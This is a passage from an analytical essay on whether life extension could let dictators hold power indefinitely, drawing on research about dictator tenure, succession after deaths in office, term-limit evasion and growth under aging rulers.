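Averages are not much comfort if one exceptional ruler could do most of the damage. In *Against immortality?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) argued that if people had stopped aging centuries ago, some dictator would have been much more likely to conquer the world and keep it. When a reader pointed to Sandberg's estimate, he called the data only somewhat reassuring. He suggested that perhaps 2% of dictators could get such an "ironclad grasp" of their country that they would hold it for more than 1,000 years, and he doubted that existing data could reveal this.

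Two percent of the 181 leaders in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's sample is about four men. If each had a 1% yearly risk of losing power from causes other than aging, there would be a 30% chance that all four were still in power after 30 years. If the risk were 0.07%, the chance would be 92%. An analyst who saw all four survive could not be confident which risk was the true one. Over 1,000 years the difference would be large, because fewer than one ruler in 20,000 would last that long at 1%, while about half would at 0.07%. Rulers grow old and die after a few decades, so nobody can observe this difference.

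The 2% figure is hypothetical, though, and it conflicts with Sandberg's average. If 2% of dictators ruled for 1,000 years, they alone would add about 20 years to the average for all dictators. Either such rulers are much rarer or Sandberg's four years is far too low.

A reader of *Forever Leaders* (Howard 2024), a short post on the same worry, made the related point that dictators differ from democratic leaders more in how much their time in power varies than in its average length. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's figures support this. The standard deviation of time in office is 7.5 years for leaders with the smallest groups of supporters and 3.7 years for those with the largest, a bigger gap than the one between their averages. Not aging might have kept Stalin in power much longer, but it would not help a ruler whom rivals kill in his first month.

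One of Cotton-Barratt's critics replied that life extension would also preserve brilliant and decent people, who would far outnumber the tyrants and could work together against them. Cotton-Barratt worried that a dictator would attack those people first. The critic's argument is more convincing for a tyrant who rules one country and has to contend with free ones than for a tyrant who already controls the world.

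### Would rivals and supporters behave the same way?

The calculations so far assume that ending aging would not change the other dangers a ruler faces. But whether people plot, rebel or stay loyal depends partly on how long they expect the ruler to last.

Some opponents put up with an old dictator because they will not have to wait long for him to die. Magni Berton and Panel (2014), in *Elderhood and compliance*, tested this idea on 149 countries from 1946 to 2001, a period with 171 outbreaks of civil conflict over control of government. They were most interested in civilian dictatorships that were not single-party regimes and had no settled way of replacing the leader. In these, each extra year of the ruler's age cut the odds of an outbreak by about 3% to 5%, depending on the model, after they accounted for his time in office. They calculated that an 80-year-old ruler is about a quarter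 as likely to face a civil war as a 30-year-old.

They found no such effect in democracies, military regimes or single-party regimes, where people have other ways to replace a leader. *Alternation through Death* (2018), the published version of the study, reports the same contrast between dictatorships and democracies for 160 countries from 1960 to 2008. If the pattern arises because people are willing to wait for an old dictator to die, an ageless dictator would lose some of his protection against revolt.

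His own officials might become more loyal, however. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model how loyalty depends on the ruler being there later to hand out rewards. Suppose the ruler has a probability *h* of living through the next period and always keeps his existing supporters, while a new ruler would keep each of them with probability *c*. A loyal supporter then keeps his privileges with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*, compared with *c* if he helps a rival take over. The advantage of loyalty is therefore *h*(1 − *c*), which is proportional to the ruler's chance of survival. If *c* is 10%, the advantage is 90 percentage points when the ruler is sure to live and 45 when he has an even chance.

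To test this, they collected the causes of death of leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it, mostly from obituaries. A leader in the last year of life with a chronic illness, such as cancer, was nearly four times as likely to lose power to domestic opponents as a healthy leader. For leaders in their last year who died of other natural causes, which supporters were less likely to see coming, the risk was about 2.5 times that of a healthy leader. Supporters who expect a ruler to die soon may not bother to put down a revolt. The Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines were chronically ill when they fell.

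Economic growth was higher under chronically ill leaders as they approached death. This fits the theory that sick rulers spend more to keep their supporters, and counts against the alternative that they fall because they govern badly. The evidence on coups and revolutions specifically is weaker. A chronic illness that would kill the leader within a year raised the risk of one by about 70%, just short of statistical significance. Age had a clearer effect, with ten more years raising the risk by about 60%.

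So old age seems to make opponents outside the regime more patient and supporters inside it less loyal. An ageless ruler would probably face more rebellions but fewer betrayals. The effect on betrayals looks larger, and it concerns rulers losing power rather than just conflicts breaking out. De Grey's critic in The New Atlantis adds that a tyrant with immortality to lose would take more care over his security. It would be overconfident to treat an ageless ruler as simply a young one, though, because an ambitious deputy can still hope to outlive a young ruler.

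### Delaying life extension

Cotton-Barratt suggested that society might ideally wait until it is mature enough to handle immortality, but he was unsure whether waiting another 200 years would be safer than starting now. He would gladly raise life expectancy by 10% or 50%, but would hesitate to multiply it by 100.

Sandberg estimates that age-related conditions kill 100,000 people a day. If that rate stays the same, about 7.3 billion people would die during a 200-year delay. Cotton-Barratt's critic illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. If the delay cut the risk of permanent totalitarian rule from 0.4% to 0.39%, a reduction of one in 10,000, such a regime would have to be as bad as 73 trillion deaths to outweigh those 7.3 billion. Only someone who gives great weight to people in the far future could accept that trade. Cotton-Barratt replied that a decision affecting the whole future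 might justify this kind of caution.

*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article from the longevity advocates at Lifespan.io, compares delaying life extension to withholding the cure for a disease that everyone has to make sure it kills one tyrant. His subjects would die of it too, and he would have decades to arrange for an heir to continue the tyranny. Delay would also be hard to enforce on dictators, since a government that wanted the treatment could fund its own research, as Russia's already does.

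Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's post pointed out that life extension will probably arrive in small steps, each adding perhaps a year. Governments could then see the effects of one treatment before the next arrived, so a 200-year ban looks like a poor choice. But small steps could also let a ruler reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity".

### Term limits

Sandberg prefers term limits and has suggested that nobody should hold the same job for more than a century. Term limits work well in established democracies, but presidents elsewhere often try to get around them.

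McKie, in *Comparative Continuismo*, counted 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who reached their term limits. Of these, 30% tried to stay longer, and most of those who tried won at least some extra time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite another study by McKie, covering 1975–2018, in which about a third of leaders tried and about half of those failed. Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, also found that about a third had tried since 2000, or about half when the strongest democracies are excluded. Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. On these figures, roughly one in five presidents who reach a limit gets past it.

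That one in five includes the rulers most relevant to this question. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz identified 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, and 12 of them stayed at least another decade or died in office. Evasion is still common. Freedom House (2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change.

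None of the presidents whom Versteeg and colleagues studied ignored the constitution outright. They used legal means, so courts, legislatures and voters often had a chance to block them. Term limits can therefore stop a president from becoming entrenched while those institutions are still independent, but a dictator who controls the institutions can have the limits removed, whether or not he ages.

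## What changes when a dictator dies in office

Keeping a ruler alive matters for value lock-in only if his death would have changed something. Most of the evidence is about regime survival, and regimes usually outlive their rulers. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied the 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The main figures below come from their summary of the article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority.

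| Outcome | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the change | 6% | 32% |
| Democracy follows, if the regime falls | 30% | 46% |

Regimes fell within a year after 13% of the deaths, and 30% of those cases led to democracy. Democracy therefore followed about 4% of all the deaths (three out of 79), compared with about 26% of other exits from office.

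Long personal rule seems to make democracy less likely afterward, however that rule ends. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also looked at personalist rulers who left office at 65 or older after at least 20 years in power. Within a year, 8% of these exits led to democracy, compared with 48% of exits by authoritarian leaders who had ruled for less than 20 years. Long-serving rulers tend to weaken the courts, parties and civic groups that a democracy would need.

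### Why officials rally around a successor

A coup or a revolt happens because people are already unhappy with the ruler. When he dies of a heart attack instead, the officials around him are mostly people who chose to support him and have jobs and money to protect. A fight over the succession could bring down the whole system, so they have good reason to agree quickly on someone who will let them keep what they have.

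Uzbekistan followed this pattern in 2016. Islam Karimov had ruled since independence in 1991, and commentators expected trouble when he fell ill. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have become interim president, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, got the job without any visible struggle.

Agreement is harder to reach where the ruler has left no strong party or army to organize it. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, 22% of highly personalized dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk of collapse.

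Even the lower risk adds up over many handovers. If a regime changed rulers every 30 years, it would go through 33 handovers in a thousand years. With a 6% chance of collapse each time, it would have about a 13% chance of surviving them all. With a 22% chance of collapse, it would have about a one in 3,600 chance. A ruler who never died would spare his regime these risks, but not the risks of war and revolt.

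### Does death itself make regimes safer?

The table doesn't show that a death in office is good for a regime, because comparing it with other exits doesn't isolate the effect of death. A revolution often removes the ruler and the regime together, so many regimes in the right-hand column had no chance of being in power a year later. Counting only regimes that survived the first year shrinks the gap from 44 percentage points to 13: 87% of those whose ruler died lasted until the fifth year, compared with 74% of those whose ruler left another way.

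The leaders who died in office had also ruled for longer, an average of 16 years compared with seven for those who left in other ways, so they had probably built stronger regimes or faced weaker opponents.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the same rulers had lived, but the record of autocracies in general gives a rough comparison. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) lists 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and ruled for a combined 4,587 years. Even if all of them had ended by 2010, the average risk of collapse would be only about 6% a year. The 13% risk after a ruler's death is about twice that. Over five years the difference disappears, because a 6% yearly risk adds up to 27%, and 24% of regimes fell within five years of a death.

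So a ruler's death probably puts his regime in more danger for a short time. These figures may understate the effect, since regimes whose rulers die in office are probably safer than average in ordinary years.

Some of the effects of a dictator's death also come before it, so a comparison that starts at the death misses them. Tanaka (2018), in *Aging gracefully?*, argues that officials expect less in return for their support as a dictator ages, which makes the regime's future less certain. Dictators can reduce that uncertainty by holding competitive elections, and Tanaka argues that older ones are more likely to do so.

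### The same party with different policies

In Geddes and colleagues' data, a ruling party that reverses its founder's policies still counts as the same regime. Uzbekistan's elite stayed in power after Karimov died, but his successor, Mirziyoyev, freed the currency, reopened borders with neighboring countries and ended the state's systematic use of forced labor in the cotton harvest.

The Soviet Union and China, Caplan's main examples of regimes that softened, changed much more. Stalin died on March 5, 1953. Within a month, his successors had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. They had also dropped the case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom Stalin's police had accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's terror in a closed speech to the party congress. But Stalin's successors kept one-party rule, collective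 farms and central planning.

Some of the change was also reversed when repression increased again under Leonid Brezhnev, who took over from Khrushchev in 1964. Brezhnev's death in 1982 began a series of handovers in which two sick old men ruled briefly before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, as Prospect recounts. Gorbachev's reforms helped to end the regime in 1991, but a five-year count would record it as surviving Brezhnev's death, because it was still in power in 1987.

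Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader leaves, especially if he was a personalist who had ruled for at least 20 years. This supports Caplan's view that successors are milder. But long-serving rulers usually become more repressive toward the end, so part of the easing may be a return to normal.

Mao Zedong died in September 1976. He had chosen Hua Guofeng to succeed him, and Hua promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice purged, had displaced Hua as the most powerful man in China. Deng allowed families to farm for profit and let in foreign investors. The Communist Party still rules China 50 years after Mao's death, but it gave up much of his economic program within a few years.

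North Korea is the best example of a ruler's system outlasting him. Kim Il Sung, its first leader, spent about two decades preparing his son, Kim Jong Il, to succeed him, and died in 1994. Kim Jong Un took over from Kim Jong Il in 2011, after much less preparation. The cult of the leader, the prison camps and the severe limits on travel and information have survived both deaths. Heredity helps explain why. Khrushchev and Deng could blame their predecessors for their countries' problems, but a Kim rules because he is descended from the founder, so attacking the founder's record would weaken his own claim to power.

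Policy has changed in North Korea too. Kim Jong Il gave the army a larger role, and his son, Kim Jong Un, moved power back toward the party. At the end of 2023, he also abandoned the goal of reunification with South Korea, which his father and grandfather had professed. A family succession can preserve much more of a ruler's program than Mao's arrangements did, but after two handovers North Korea had still dropped one of its founder's central aims.

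### Iran in 2026

In Iran, power also passed recently from father to son, though the father did not die naturally. On February 28, 2026, a US-Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba was appointed about a week later. By early June, Mojtaba had issued a dozen written messages repeating his father's confrontational ideology, according to *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report published by Space War, but he had not appeared in public.

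It is unclear how much he rules. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who have led decision-making since the killing. In July he missed his father's main funeral ceremonies and did not send a written message. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that Iranians were left guessing about his plans.

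Iran's regime survived those first months, and its official ideology hardly changed. But this is weak evidence about natural deaths, because a foreign attack gives officials an extra reason to stay united. Iran's powerful clerics and Revolutionary Guard also make it less dependent on one man than a personalist regime is.

Cameroon may soon provide a more typical case. Its president, Paul Biya, is 93 and won a disputed eighth term in 2025. In August 2026, *The world's oldest president left for a 'brief stay' in Europe* (Princewill, 2026) reported that he had been away for two months. He had returned by late October, amid rumors of his death, according to *As President Paul Biya returns to Cameroon, can he still rule?* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026).

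### Economic growth after a ruler's death

A single succession can't show whether the new ruler caused the changes that followed or they would have happened anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, addressed this problem by looking at economic growth. Leaders often fall because the economy is doing badly, so growth may recover after they leave, no matter who takes over. They therefore studied 57 leaders, in democracies as well as autocracies, who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

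For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then checked whether the changes were larger than the country's usual ups and downs. If yearly growth varies randomly with variance σ², the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5 by chance alone. Their statistic, *J*, is the actual variance divided by this figure. In their model it works out as:

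*J* = 1 + 5θ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

Here θ is how much yearly growth changes when leader quality changes by one standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. *J* is 1 if leaders make no difference to growth, but also if every successor has the same quality as his predecessor.

For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was 1.00. For the 29 autocrats it was 1.62, which would be unlikely by chance. If successive autocrats are unrelated in quality, this means a difference of one standard deviation in quality changes growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. The result held when Jones and Olken ignored the first two years after the death, so it wasn't just temporary disruption. They found nothing unusual when they ran the main test on dates five or six years before the deaths.

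The effect on economic growth was strongest in autocracies without political parties and did not appear in autocracies with them. However, the first group contains only nine deaths and the second only 15. A party also does not always prevent a large change. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but there was no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

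Growth did not usually improve, though. After an autocrat's death, it rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986, but other countries did worse under the next ruler.

Easterly and Pennings (2020) find in *Leader Value Added* that few individual leaders have a statistically significant effect on growth. Both findings can be true, because a group of leaders can differ by more than chance even when each leader's record is too short and noisy to judge.

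If rulers differ this much, a country takes a bigger risk with one ageless ruler than with several in succession. An autocrat one standard deviation below average would lower growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. After 50 years under him, the country would have about 35% of the income it would have had under an average ruler. If five rulers of unrelated quality governed for ten years each, good and bad ones would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of their average effect on annual growth would be 0.9 points instead of 2.1.

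### Would a ruler with more time govern better?

An ageless dictator would arguably be better for the economy than a mortal one. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A bandit passing through takes everything, while one who plans to stay leaves people enough to keep producing, so he can take more later. An old dictator may start to behave like the bandit passing through.

*No Country for Old Men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, 2011) models a dictator who decides how to spread the economy's resources over his reign, knowing that he may die or lose power. In the model, if either risk rises, he has less reason to save for later, and growth falls.

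A simple textbook version shows how this works. Suppose that the economy's resources would grow at a rate *r* if the ruler took nothing. He discounts the future by δ a year out of impatience, and he faces a yearly risk *m* of dying and *p* of being overthrown. If each doubling of his spending is worth the same to him, his best plan is to take a share δ + *m* + *p* of the resources every year, so growth is:

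*g* = *r* − δ − *m* − *p*

If *r* is 10%, δ is 2% and *p* is 3%, a ruler of about 60 with a 1% yearly risk of death would choose 4% growth. At about 80, with a 6% risk, he would let the economy shrink by 1% a year.

In this version, ending aging would bring *m* close to zero, but the ruler would still have to worry about being overthrown. Growth would be just under 5%, less than a percentage point higher than under the 60-year-old. An ageless dictator would therefore plan much like a young dictator today, and many young dictators have ruined their countries.

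Jong-A-Pin and Mierau tested their model on dictators from 116 countries. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, years and individual dictators, so they were not just comparing good rulers with bad ones. The evidence supported the model's predictions, even after they accounted for time in office. But a dictator's health and judgment can also decline as he ages, which is hard to separate from the effect of his shorter time horizon. A treatment that stopped aging might help with both.

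Other evidence is less favorable to the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found higher growth under chronically ill leaders, which doesn't fit the theory because those leaders had very short horizons. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed after he died. If old rulers govern badly because they are running out of time, growth should recover more after they die than after younger rulers die, although 57 deaths may be too few to show the difference.

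Long rule may also do harm that life extension would make worse. Papaioannou and van Zanden, in *The Dictator Effect*, argue that dictators become more corrupt the longer they stay, which lowers growth, raises inflation and weakens institutions. They suggest that part of the reason may be that dictators have fewer years left to plan for. If that is the main reason, life extension would help, but if power itself corrupts, an ageless ruler would keep becoming more corrupt. Existing data can't settle this, because every dictator who has ruled for a long time has also aged.

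A short time horizon is only one of the problems with personalist rule. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that growth from 1961 to 2010 averaged 1.37% a year in personalist autocracies, compared with 2.31% in other autocracies and 2.4% in democracies. The paper links the gap to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Personalist rulers can seize property because no party or legislature stops them, and they make bad decisions because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Life extension would not change either problem. A ruler with centuries ahead of him would have more reason to build roads and schools, but also more reason to pay for surveillance and loyal troops.
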